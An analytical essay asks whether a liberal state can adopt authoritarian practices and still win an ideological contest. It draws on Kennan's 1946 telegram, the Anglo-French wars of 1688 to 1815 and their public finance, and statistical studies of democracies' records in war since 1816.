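# Can a State Adopt Authoritarian Practices and Still Win an Ideological Contest?

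## The argument and what would count as evidence

George Kennan, a diplomat at the United States embassy in Moscow, made a well-known statement of the idea that a free country can lose to an authoritarian rival by coming to resemble it. In a long telegram to Washington in February 1946, published by the National Security Archive, he described how the Soviet Union saw the world and what it was likely to do, and closed with five pieces of advice. The last was that Americans needed the courage to keep to their own methods, because the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that they would let themselves "become like those with whom we are coping".

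Kennan thought the West needed strength as well as good conduct. In the same telegram he called Soviet power "highly sensitive to logic of force" and predicted that it would usually withdraw where it met strong resistance. But he judged the West as a whole by far the stronger side, so the outcome would depend on its cohesion and vigour. Communism, he wrote, was a parasite that fed only on diseased tissue, and every bold measure that solved a problem in American society was worth more against Moscow than a thousand diplomatic notes. He wanted officials to study the Soviet Union with a doctor's detachment, tell the public plainly about it, and offer other nations a picture of a world they might want. Many Europeans were tired and frightened, and he thought they cared more about security than abstract freedom.

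A year later, in an article for a wider public, Kennan (1947) presented the idea as a test of national character. Americans would pass it, and so survive, if they could "measure up to" the best in their own traditions. By then Washington had taken a firmer line towards Moscow, and Kennan, according to *Mr X and Containment*, was now trying to counter the "irrational alarm" of Americans who assumed that war was inevitable.

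His warning raises a question that still applies after the Soviet Union's collapse. Can a state that limits its rulers and protects dissent use the methods of a state that does neither and still win an ideological contest? Such a contest is a rivalry over which political system people consider worth living under, supporting or copying.

### Authoritarian practices and authoritarian states

Political scientists usually call a state authoritarian if it does not hold free and fair elections. Under that definition, an elected government does nothing authoritarian unless it steals an election or dissolves parliament, so it doesn't help with Kennan's worry. In *What authoritarianism is ... and is not*, Marlies Glasius (2018) proposed classifying practices as well as regimes. Glasius defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions, in an organised setting, that sabotages a political actor's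 accountability to the people it controls or to their representatives. Those in power are accountable if they must explain themselves to a body that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences.

Officials can sabotage accountability by keeping information secret or spreading disinformation. They can also silence critics by intimidating them, punishing them or buying them off. One of Glasius's examples is Hungary's 2010 media law, which gave a party-controlled body the power to impose prohibitive fines on broadcasters without any formal censorship.

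The definition excludes a single lie, because it is not a pattern, and a government that lacks the capacity to account for itself, because it is not sabotaging accountability. Secrecy can be legitimate where the procedure for deciding what stays secret is public, or where officials brief a parliamentary committee in confidence. Glasius also distinguishes authoritarian practices from illiberal ones, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity. When Rodrigo Duterte, as president of the Philippines, endorsed the killing of drug users, the practice was illiberal but not authoritarian, because he did so openly and apparently with considerable public support. Censorship is both illiberal and authoritarian, as was the secret American detention programme that began in 2002, in which officials arbitrarily held and tortured people and then hid this from Congress.

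By this definition, much of what a threatened state does to grow stronger is not authoritarian. Conscription, heavy taxes, a state-directed arms industry and classified weapon designs are all compatible with accountability, so long as a legislature votes for them and can inspect and end them. Anyone who objects that these measures copy the enemy needs a reason other than authoritarianism. But the definition also requires a state to be accountable to anyone under its control, which for Glasius includes foreign prisoners held outside its borders.

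### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument against imitation runs as follows.

1. A liberal state and an authoritarian rival compete over which political system people at home and abroad regard as worth living under, supporting or copying.
2. What the liberal state defends in this contest is its liberal institutions: the courts, legislatures, free press, civil rights, independent universities and private firms that limit rulers and protect dissent.
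3. Authoritarian practices damage those institutions.
4. So a state that adopts enough of these practices no longer has what it set out to defend.
5. Liberal institutions are also a source of power, because they help a state to borrow, invent, attract allies and correct its mistakes.
6. So authoritarian practices cost a liberal state more power and appeal than they gain for it.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the constitutive claim, that a state which becomes like its rival has lost by definition, whatever happens on the battlefield. Steps 5 and 6 make up the causal claim. People often conflate the two, which makes the causal claim seem more certain than it is.

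No battle or survey could refute the constitutive claim, since it depends on what counts as losing. It still has some force, because a government that says it is fighting for freedom cannot coherently treat the end of freedom as a success. Even advocates of a very hard line have accepted this. *NSC 68* (1950), a top-secret National Security Council report to President Truman, called for a rapid build-up of strength and gave the country's fundamental purpose as assuring "the integrity and vitality of our free society".

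Step 4 does not specify how much is "enough". The same officials held that measures to frustrate the Kremlin, "covert or overt, violent or non-violent", would not endanger the integrity of the American system, provided that they suited that purpose and were not so excessive as to make enemies of the peoples under Soviet rule. Kennan shared their premise about what the country was defending, yet he gave a warning and they gave permission, because the premise does not determine how far is too far. Nearly everyone would say that a country had gone too far if it became what the political scientist Harold Lasswell called a garrison state, with specialists in violence in charge of society. The answer is less clear for a practice that lasts two years, affects only foreigners, or stops when a court objects. Democracy ratings can show how far a country has moved, but somebody still has to decide what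 counts as too far. In 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies may use AI for defence except where it would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and his rule leaves the same question open.

The causal claim, by contrast, can turn out to be false. Zack Cooper and Laura Rosenberger made a modern version of it in Foreign Affairs, arguing that democracies respond better to their citizens, direct resources more efficiently, attract talented people from abroad and have more creative public debate because ideas compete. In *The Return of Great Power Rivalry*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig finds recurring democratic advantages in seven case studies, from Athens and Persia to the Cold War, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's guide to the book.

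Cooper and Rosenberger attach the conditions that the democracies must be "well-functioning" and the markets "properly governed". If every democracy that does badly is then found to have been badly governed, the causal claim becomes as hard to refute as the constitutive one. Step 6 is also a claim about net effect, so evidence that censorship or torture lost a country friends does not establish it. The practice may have gained something too, and the gain and the loss may be hard to compare, as with a foiled attack and a lost ally.

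### Strength and liberty in combination

A state can be strong or weak, and liberal or illiberal. The two sides of the debate expect different outcomes for each combination.

| Combination | Those who see a democratic advantage expect | Those who see an authoritarian advantage expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and liberal | The most durable position: free institutions feed strength, and strength makes the example attractive | Success that owes more to size, wealth or location than to freedom |
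| Weak and liberal | A dangerous condition, but one that credit, allies and open debate can cure | Defeat, since slow decisions and scruples leave the initiative to the rival |
| Strong and illiberal | Impressive results for a time, then decline as bad news stops reaching the top and talent leaves | Lasting strength, which other states will copy |
| Weak and illiberal | The place where imitation ends | The result of bad economic policy, which a better-run autocracy can avoid |

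Hardly anyone in this debate prefers a strong illiberal state to a strong liberal one. Participants disagree about what a weak liberal state should do, and whether giving up some liberty would make it stronger or leave it both weak and illiberal.

Europe between the world wars is an awkward case for the democratic side. "People tend to follow winners," Robert Kagan (2016) writes in *Weight of Geopolitics*, and the democracies then looked weak and in retreat while fascist regimes seemed vigorous. Azar Gat (2007) goes further in *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, arguing that fascism and Nazism generated mass enthusiasm while democracy seemed old and dispirited. Statistical evidence supports the general pattern. In *From Shocks to Waves*, Seva Gunitsky (2014) found that abrupt shifts in power among the leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism,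 independently of domestic conditions in the countries that changed.

If people copy states for their power as much as for their principles, a state that keeps its institutions intact but lets its power decline may lose the ideological contest as well as the war. This is an objection to any version of the argument that treats liberty as sufficient. It is a weaker objection to step 5, because showing that people imitate powerful states does not explain how the leading states became powerful.

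### The case for an authoritarian advantage

*NSC 68* gave unusually concrete reasons for thinking that an unaccountable rival has the advantage. It argued that surprise would matter greatly in the opening phase of an atomic war, and that a police state had "an enormous advantage" in the secrecy and central decision that surprise requires. It listed four more advantages in negotiation: the Soviet Union could hide the facts about itself while learning the facts about others, largely ignore public opinion, act without consulting allies, and influence opinion in other countries while insulating its own people. It also argued that the free world's scruples limited its means of prevention and retaliation.

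Writers on technology now make a similar case about China. *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* (The American Mind, 2025) argues that AI suits a government that centralises data, sets clear goals and treats behaviour as something to monitor and manage. On this view, the United States may invent more than China and still fall behind in using its inventions.

These points rest on an argument about asymmetry. A liberal state that suspends some liberties and survives can restore them later, but if it loses a war to a totalitarian state, it can no longer protect anyone's liberty. As the National Security Council put it, "defeat at the hands of the totalitarian is total defeat." By this reasoning, even a small chance of conquest could justify a large temporary sacrifice of liberty.

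The asymmetry argument is sound if the practice lowers the risk of defeat and the sacrifice is temporary, but its users tend to assume both. Glasius found illegitimate secrecy entrenched in American security agencies whichever party held the presidency, which gives some reason to doubt that the sacrifice is temporary. The list of Soviet advantages came from officials making the case for a build-up, and it covered what a closed state could do but not the disadvantages of being closed. For example, a government that ignores public opinion and hides the facts about its own country may also stop learning them.

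Even the advocates do not recommend imitation. The American Mind essay concedes that the United States cannot match China's "directive velocity" without betraying its democratic character, and instead proposes export controls, investment in talent and closer work with allies. The Council acknowledged that military victory alone would affect the conflict of ideas only partially and perhaps only temporarily.

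### How to tell who is losing

A state can lose an ideological contest without losing a war, so evidence of defeat has to come from several places. Foreign opinion of the state may fall, and its allies may distance themselves. People may leave, or stop wanting to move there. Other countries may stop copying its institutions and start copying its rival's. Its own citizens may withdraw their consent until the system collapses.

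Opinion is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to misread, because a country's rating doesn't separate views of how it governs itself from views of how it treats other countries. Kyiv Post's *US Global Image Falls Below Russia Under Trump, Survey Finds* reports that an annual survey published in May 2026 gave the United States a net rating of −16 percent and Russia −11 percent, the first time the United States had ranked lower. This may not reflect domestic misrule. The founder of the organisation behind the survey, quoted in Al-Monitor's *Global perceptions US fall below Russia under Trump survey finds* (2026), blamed foreign policy, including widespread tariffs and strain in the transatlantic relationship.

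*Reactions to US liberal democratic decay* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Grahn and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger design. It uses a survey that was already under way in 35 European countries in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. It was largely chance whether people were interviewed before or after the ruling, and American foreign policy did not change in between. People interviewed afterwards had less favourable views of the United States. However, they were reacting to what the researchers call liberal retrenchment. The ruling was not an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense, because it was published and did not silence critics.

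A worse image also does not necessarily mean less support. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and colleagues ran survey experiments in twelve countries for *Democratic Backsliding Damages Favorable U.S. Image Among the Global Public*. News of American backsliding lowered favourability, but they found little evidence that it lowered willingness to cooperate.

Alliances and emigration are stronger evidence than survey answers because they involve giving something up. American planners treated them that way in 1950, when they proposed psychological warfare to encourage "mass defections from Soviet allegiance" in a programme summarised in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War*. But migrants also move for wages, and governments ally against whoever threatens them. Gat points out that Britain and France, both liberal states, came together before 1914 to balance Germany, after years of bitter antagonism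 towards each other.

Imitation is similarly ambiguous. Rising powers spread their type of regime through coercion and inducement as well as emulation, as the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Gunitsky's later book explains, but only emulation is a sign of appeal.

A state can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Kennan noticed in 1947 that the Soviet Union's ideological pull was strongest beyond the reach of its police, and compared it to the light of a star that might already be dead. He thought that if anything broke the unity of the Communist Party, the country could change overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest. Foreign admiration is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is sound. Collapse is the most conclusive evidence, but it may come decades after the practices that led to it.

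Even if all the signs point the same way, something other than governance may explain them. Wealth is the obvious candidate, since the side with the larger economic base tends to win long rivalries if it can mobilise in time, according to the Atlantic Council's *In an age of great-power competition, democracy is an advantage*. Yet wealth may itself be a product of institutions. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues that found substantial long-run gains in national income from democratisation. Comparing only equally rich states would then leave out part of the effect of governance, while a comparison that ignores wealth may attribute to freedom an advantage that came from coal and farmland.

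Population and geography raise the same problem more sharply. Liberal democracies were on the winning side in both world wars and the Cold War, but Gat argues that the United States was on that side every time, with more power than the next two states combined. The three victories are therefore closer to a single observation than to three. Germany and Japan, in Gat's account, "were too small", while Canada, Australia and New Zealand had much the same liberal inheritance as the United States and never became great powers. Governance still plays a part in the explanation, since Gat grants that free institutions helped to draw the immigrants who made the United States so large, and that Hitler's habit of dividing authority among rivals contributed to the chaos in German war production.

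Regime type may matter less than the state's ability to carry out its decisions, a view that The American Interest's review of *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020) attributes to Francis Fukuyama. If so, a competent autocracy and a competent democracy might both outperform their disorganised counterparts.

Because of these difficulties, some cases provide much better evidence than others. A country that changes its practices while its wealth, location and enemies stay much the same is more informative than a comparison between two very different countries. A long rivalry in which the freer state succeeded with fewer people and less land is also more informative, because size cannot explain its success.

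## Britain against France, 1688 to 1815: how limits on the crown paid for war

Britain fought seven major wars against France between 1689 and 1815 and emerged as the leading power in the world. France had five times Britain's population early in the rivalry and three times towards the end. It also had about twice the national income, on one of several competing estimates, as the historian Lawrence Stone noted in The New York Review of Books in 1990. Size therefore can't explain Britain's success. England's form of government had changed shortly before the wars began, while its location and resources stayed much the same. In 1688 opponents of James II drove him from the throne, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on terms that limited royal power. An influential theory holds that those limits helped Britain win the wars by letting the government borrow more money at lower interest.

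### Why lenders distrusted the Stuart kings

A ruler above the law can borrow money and refuse to repay it. Lenders who know this will either refuse to lend or charge more interest to cover the risk. Suppose a merchant can earn a safe 4 percent a year in Holland. If the merchant thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that a king will keep the whole sum, the king must offer about 5 percent to match the Dutch return on average. If the chance is 9 percent, the king must offer just over 14 percent.

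A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. But North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that concern for reputation fails to protect lenders in a major war. A ruler fighting for survival cares little about the loans he may want in ten years' time, so he is more tempted to default just when he has more need to borrow. Lenders can foresee this, so the ruler needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because he would be punished for breaking it.

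The early Stuart kings gave lenders little reason to trust them. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent and repaid the money only in 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. The courts offered little protection because the king could dismiss judges at will, and two chief justices lost their posts for ruling against the Crown.

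The Crown called these levies loans, which, unlike taxes, did not need Parliament's consent. Royal officials imprisoned some of those who refused to lend. The levies were close to what Glasius means by an authoritarian practice, because the king used them to avoid answering to the body that represented the people who paid.

### What Parliament changed

After 1688 the king could no longer alter the terms of a loan on his own. Parliament recovered the exclusive right to raise new taxes and gained the right to audit how the government spent them. Only a criminal conviction or a vote of both Houses could now remove a judge. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay it. From 1698 a separate fund covered any shortfall in these taxes.

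In 1694 the subscribers to a £1.2 million government loan formed a company, the Bank of England, which then managed the government's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying interest on its old debts, the Bank could cut off new loans. Poast (2015) argues in *Central banks at war* that such banks play the key role in helping governments borrow in wartime.

William had good reasons to keep to the bargain. Parliament had just replaced one king and could replace another, and it gave him enough revenue to fight France in return for his lost discretion. Lenders responded quickly, subscribing a third of the Bank's loan on the first day and the rest within two weeks. The national debt rose from between 2 and 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697. North and Weingast drew the following figures from several sources and offer those for spending and debt only as a guide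 to trends.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30% (short-term) |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8–14% (1693–94) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate. Britain's debt grew about fiftyfold while its interest rate fell, and North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

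### From cheap credit to military power

A government that borrows £10 million with no fixed repayment date owes only the interest. At 3 percent, the rate Britain paid in 1731, the loan costs taxpayers £300,000 a year. At 5 percent, roughly the return on French government debt in the early 1750s, it costs £500,000, enough to support a debt of nearly £17 million at Britain's rate. At the 14 percent England paid in 1693, it would cost £1.4 million a year, more than three quarters of England's total government spending in 1688.

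Apart from the 14 percent, these are peacetime rates, and the French figure comes from one of the monarchy's better periods. A partial default in 1770 pushed French rates up. Velde and Weir (1992), in *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746–1793*, found that the monarchy paid high interest even on its safest debt, and still more on the debt it was most likely to default on. They trace the default risk to institutional obstacles to raising taxes.

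Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, developed the British case into a general theory of long rivalries. Lenders in a liberal state can punish leaders who default, so the state can raise more money from an economy of a given size. It can also borrow in an emergency and repay gradually instead of raising taxes steeply during the war. Because sudden heavy taxes discourage work and investment, a state that avoids them can fight for longer without damaging the economy that pays for the war.

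Britain fits this description for most of the period. Stone cites an estimate that loans covered up to 75 percent of the cost of Britain's wars between 1702 and 1783. The loans also paid for allies. In 1741 the politician Henry Pelham called the country's credit almost a miracle, because it had furnished German states with "such vast sums of money" in return for troops.

The French crown's other ways to raise money were expensive. It sold hereditary offices that carried exemption from tax, which brought in cash once but cost the treasury money for generations. It also borrowed through the General Farms, a company of financiers that collected taxes for the king. This made some royal debt credible without a parliament but obstructed tax reform, according to *The Cost of Credibility*. France helped defeat Britain in the American War of Independence, which ended in 1783. Six years later, its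 finances had failed so badly that the king had to summon the Estates General, the national assembly that began the Revolution.

Schultz and Weingast apply the same theory to the Cold War. The United States could pay for an arms race by borrowing from willing lenders, and its federal debt roughly tripled in the 1980s. Soviet leaders could default at will, so they had no comparable source of voluntary credit, and military spending competed more directly with consumption and investment. This case is much weaker evidence than the British one. Britain outlasted a rival with more people and a larger economy, whereas the Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and centrally planned, and either fact could explain why Moscow struggled to keep up.

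### How much was due to the constitution?

The timing of the fall in British interest rates does not fit North and Weingast's argument well. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that conditions in the wider capital market contributed much to the eventual fall. Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European states that gave property less protection. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that institutional reform does not lower a state's borrowing costs in the short run.

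Their evidence is about interest rates, though, and the sudden change in the 1690s was in how much the government could borrow. Being able to borrow sixteen times as much as before is useful even at high interest. So the objection weakens the claim that the new constitution quickly made credit cheap more than the claim that it made large loans possible.

Parliament protected lenders even though most of its members were landowners, who stood to gain from a default because taxes on land helped to service the debt. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, attributes this to party politics. Financiers held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons, but they belonged to a broader coalition, the Whig party. Its landowning members supported them on debt in return for support on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Party leaders could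 enforce this deal, partly by influencing who stood for election.

When the rival Tories took over in 1710, Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent within months and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. The next year it made holders of short-term navy debt accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead of repayment. Stasavage estimates that interest rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both Houses than when the Tories did, although the sample is small. MR Online's review of his later book points out that rates fell well before the Tories lost power in 1714, and attributes this to the Treaty of Utrecht, which ended the war with France. The period is too short to easily separate the effect of peace from that of the party in power.

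Stasavage's French evidence gives stronger reason to doubt that a legislature is enough to reassure lenders. A 1715 proposal to limit the French crown's powers was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt. Creditors had few seats in French assemblies, so a stronger assembly would probably have been worse for them. Limits on a ruler reassure lenders only if the lenders or their allies hold some of the veto power. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from seven centuries of European history, and adds that institutions that made debt safe sometimes left society no better off.

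Britain's financial strength came from taxes as well as credit. In *The Sinews of Power*, the book Stone was reviewing, John Brewer argued that eighteenth-century Britain was a formidable tax state, in some ways the most centralised in Europe. By about 1810 taxes took around 12 percent of national income, and by 1812–1815 around 18 percent, two or three times the French share. A closely supervised civilian bureaucracy collected these taxes. In the wars of 1793 to 1815, the most expensive of the period, loans covered only 40 percent of the cost, after the government introduced an income tax.

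A state that collects more tax can borrow more under any constitution, so some of lenders' apparent trust in Parliament may have been trust in the tax collectors. But Stone notes that the British accepted high taxes partly because Parliament had approved them and the rich had no large exemptions. War debts did not push every government to build a strong tax system, and *Paying for War and Building States* (2017) attributes the difference between England and France to the political coalitions that formed around repaying those debts.

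A narrower version of the theory survives these objections. Although the settlement of 1688 did not make borrowing cheap by itself, it let creditors block a default as long as they had enough allies, and it made heavy taxes easier to accept. Over several decades these advantages let Britain sustain wars that strained France to breaking point. The limits on the king made the state as a whole stronger, although accountability is often treated as a handicap in war.

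However, this is evidence for limited government, not for democracy. The electorate was small and easily corrupted, and Parliament answered mainly to people with property. Britain also did not need to govern everyone accountably to have good credit. Brewer argues that it exported despotism to Ireland, India and, to a lesser extent, America while keeping considerable liberty at home. Despotism in Ireland and India did not prevent Britain from becoming the leading world power. But in America, the attempt to tax colonists who had no seats in Parliament led to a revolution and the loss of the colonies.

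### When a state can direct its citizens' savings

The mechanism depends on lenders who can refuse to lend or punish a default, and even some modern democracies lack such lenders. According to the political scientist Nikhil Kalyanpur, Sebastian Saiegh found that democracies in the developing world reschedule their debts more often than autocracies and pay no less interest once risk is taken into account. Schultz and Weingast's theory assumes that creditors live in the country and have political influence there, but poorer countries often borrow from foreigners, who have no vote.

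An authoritarian government can also borrow cheaply from its citizens if it controls the banks, sets the interest on deposits and stops people from moving money abroad, because savers then have nowhere better to put their money. China, where the state directs a great deal of investment, is the most important current example. A low interest rate in such a system doesn't show that lenders trust the government.

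The Stuarts' four forced loans between 1604 and 1625 raised about £385,000 in total, less than a third of what volunteers lent through the Bank of England in under two weeks. But the Stuarts' subjects could bury their silver, and a modern state can force people to lend more easily because it can see what is in their bank accounts. The Soviet government pressed its citizens to buy bonds for decades, then in 1957 postponed repayment for twenty years, and remained in power. A modern autocracy can therefore finance itself at home without a credible commitment to repay.

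An autocracy that holds down the interest its savers earn still suffers for it, mostly through slower growth. Savers who earn little have less to spend, and people invest less if they think the government may take the proceeds. Officials who can borrow at an artificially low rate are also more likely to fund projects that are not worth the money. Foreign suppliers and lenders can still refuse, so the British mechanism still constrains an autocracy that has to buy its weapons or borrow abroad. It is a much weaker constraint on a large country with high savings and its own arms industry, where the damage may take decades to show, longer than most wars last.

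## Wars since 1816: do democracies fight better?

Limits on a ruler can help a state in war by giving it cheap credit, and they may help in other ways. A government that has to face its critics may avoid hopeless wars, and soldiers may fight harder for a state that answers to them. Since the 1990s political scientists have tested these ideas by counting who won the wars of the past two centuries. Democracies do much better in the simplest counts, but the counts include few wars, and a few decisions about how to classify them can remove much of the lead.

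### The win rates

Most of these studies combine two sources. The Correlates of War database lists wars since 1816, including which states took part, which side attacked and which side won. The Polity index scores each country each year from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Researchers usually count a country with a score of 6 or more as a democracy.

Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, found that democracies were more likely than not to win their wars against autocracies. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated the count with later data and found that democracies had won 23 of 28 wars, or 82 percent, excluding three draws. To explain the pattern, Lake argued that rulers use the state to extract income from society, and can extract more where society finds it hard to control them. In his account, this gives autocrats a stronger motive to expand, while democracies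 interfere less with their economies and have more wealth to fight with.

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam separated the states that started a war from those that were attacked. Each entry in the table below is one country's part in one war, and the table again leaves out draws.

| Type of government | Won as initiator | Won as target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
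| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

A state "won" in this dataset if it came closer than its enemy to achieving its military goals by the end of the fighting. Critics object that some of these victories, such as Israel's over Egypt in 1956, brought no lasting benefit. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) replies that scholars can agree much more easily on whether an army was destroyed than on whether a war was worthwhile twenty years later. Counting only victories with lasting benefits would also exclude many won by autocracies, including Nazi Germany's conquests of Poland, Norway and France.

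### Careful choices or better soldiers?

Reiter and Stam's main explanation is that democracies choose their wars more carefully. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office, whereas an autocrat can use repression to stay in power. Elected leaders should also have better information, because a free press exposes weak arguments and officers promoted on merit can report bad news without fear of punishment.

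The argument about information matters most for a state considering authoritarian practices. Desch describes a calculation that the political scientist Bruce Russett used to show the value of wide participation. If 1,000 people judge a question independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of being correct, a majority vote will be right 99.9 percent of the time. But if official disinformation lowers each person's chance to 45 percent, the majority will almost always be wrong.

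Desch doubts that the public's judgement has much effect, because the few people who direct a war know far more than everyone else. Reiter acknowledges that secrecy is a further difficulty. The theory relies on open debate to stop foolish attacks, but a government often has to plan an attack in secret to achieve surprise.

Democratic leaders also may not have stronger incentives than autocrats to avoid losing wars. Desch expects both to be wary, since a defeated prime minister risks losing office and a defeated autocrat risks prison, exile or death. Elections can even push a leader into a bad war. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes 2009) argues that Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam partly because he feared that withdrawal would set off a backlash and destroy his programme of domestic reform, although senior officials knew that escalation promised a long and costly stalemate.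 Reiter regards Vietnam as an exception, a war that a democracy arguably started with only moderate confidence of winning.

The other explanation is that democracies' soldiers fight better, showing more initiative and better leadership, but the evidence for this is weaker. Reiter and Stam took their ratings of these qualities from a database of battles compiled for the US Army. A member of the compilers' staff told Desch that these ratings were the least carefully checked entries and largely a matter of judgement. According to Desch, military historians agree that the three best armies of the twentieth century in initiative and leadership were Israel's between 1948 and 1973 and Germany's in each of the world wars, when Germany was an authoritarian state.

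### How a win rate moves

The most striking figure in the table is that democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started. One of the 14 is Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, which the Correlates of War project originally classed as a draw. Reiter and Stam left out the Vietnam War because they considered it a draw. If both wars are counted as draws, and the United States is treated as having started the Vietnam War, democracies won 13 of 16, or 81 percent.

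The same rule has to apply to dictatorships. North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 both ended in stalemate, and including them lowers the dictatorships' record from 21 wins in 35 wars to 21 in 37, or 57 percent. With four wars now treated differently, democracies still lead, but by 24 percentage points instead of 33, and the statistical case is weaker. If the type of government made no difference, luck alone would produce a lead as large as the original one less than 2 percent of the time. It would produce a lead as large as the new one about 8 percent of the time, which is above the conventional 5 percent limit.

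Downes made this kind of change across the whole dataset. Once draws counted as a possible outcome, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, either as initiators or as targets. Downes also reconsidered the states that joined a war already under way. They could see which side was ahead, so their victories are weak evidence that they judge risks well. Reiter and Stam replied later that year in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*. A statistically insignificant result does not prove that democracy has no effect, since a moderate advantage could easily go undetected in so few wars.

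Desch mainly disputes which wars are a fair test. The usual count treats the Second World War as one democratic victory, but Desch divides it into three wars. Germany quickly defeated several democracies in 1940, although the two sides were about equally powerful. Germany deployed about 85 percent of its army against the Soviet Union for most of the later European war, so an autocracy did most of the fighting on the winning side. In the Pacific, the Allies produced thirteen times as much iron and steel as Japan.

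Desch therefore excluded wars that a democracy won mainly through an autocratic ally, and wars in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on two of three measures: iron and steel production, troops and population. After he also excluded wars that mattered far more to one side than to the other, few wars were left.

| Wars counted | Victories for the democratic or more democratic side |
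|---|---|
| Wars involving a clear democracy, without draws | 23 of 28 (82%) |
| The same, counting draws as failures to win | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| The same, fair tests only | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All wars between a more and a less democratic side, without draws | 36 of 51 (71%) |
| The same, fair tests only | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Even the last figure is uncertain. Desch's appendix lists a Central American war of 1885 as a defeat for the more democratic side, but a footnote lists it as a victory. If the footnote is right, the more democratic side won 13 of 21, or 62 percent. The more democratic side can also be barely democratic. Its victories in the fair tests include imperial Japan's defeat of Russia in 1904–05 and conquest of Manchuria in the 1930s.

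But Desch's filter has a serious flaw. If democracies win because they pick fights with weaker opponents, removing every mismatch removes the wars in which the theory expects them to do well. The filter also hides any advantage from greater wealth or more allies. Desch accepts that a mismatch should count if the type of government caused it, but sees little evidence that it did.

Desch also argued that democracy has one of the smallest effects of any factor in Reiter and Stam's own model. Raising an initiator's democracy score by one point added less than 3 percentage points to its chance of winning, while the figures for military power and terrain were many times larger. But these figures are hard to compare, because one point is a small step on a scale from −10 to 10, whereas one unit of military power, measured as a share of the total, is the difference between having none and having all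 of it. By the same arithmetic, a ten-point rise in the democracy score would add roughly 27 percentage points, although such estimates are reliable only for small changes.

### Education, coups and the quality of an army

There have been far more battles than wars, so studying battles is a way around the shortage of cases. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long studied 381 battles fought since 1900, though only 223 had complete enough data for their main analysis. They measured success by the ratio of the attacker's casualties to the defender's, which distinguishes a narrow victory from a rout.

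In Biddle and Long's first model, more democratic armies inflicted more losses for each loss they suffered, even after allowing for numbers, tanks, aircraft and artillery. But this model explained only 4 percent of the variation between battles. Biddle and Long then added the average schooling of each population, whether one state had recently had more coups than the other, and each country's main religion as a rough measure of culture. The new model explained 42 percent. Armies from better-educated countries with fewer coups did much better, and when countries were alike in the other respects measured, the more democratic army did worse.

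Biddle and Long do not settle whether democracy produces education and good relations between soldiers and politicians. If it does, they have shown how democracy helps an army. If those advantages have other causes, democracy has been credited with the effects of schools and loyal officers.

Its data are also poor. It relies on a later version of the database that Reiter and Stam used. Army historians checked 159 entries in the original version and judged two thirds of them wrong. Biddle and Long removed duplicate battles and corrected 6 of the 33 entries they checked. They argue that the remaining errors are random, and that random errors are more likely to hide a real pattern than to create a false one. That is a reasonable defence of their findings on education and coups, but not of their use of religion as a crude measure of culture.

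### Armies built to protect the ruler

The finding about coups suggests a more precise explanation than regime type. A ruler who fears the army may coup-proof it, which means organising it to protect the ruler from a coup even if this makes it less able to fight. Biddle and Long list the usual methods: promoting officers for loyalty, moving commanders often, dividing the chain of command, and preventing units from communicating with each other. Each makes it harder for officers both to conspire and to coordinate an attack.

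In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge used this trade-off to explain why some dictatorships fight badly and others very well. She argued that the difference depends on whether the ruler fears a coup more than a foreign enemy. North and South Vietnam were both authoritarian. South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their generals, and coup-proofing left much of their army ineffective despite American equipment and training. North Vietnam's Communist Party was secure enough to promote able officers, train them hard and let them make decisions.

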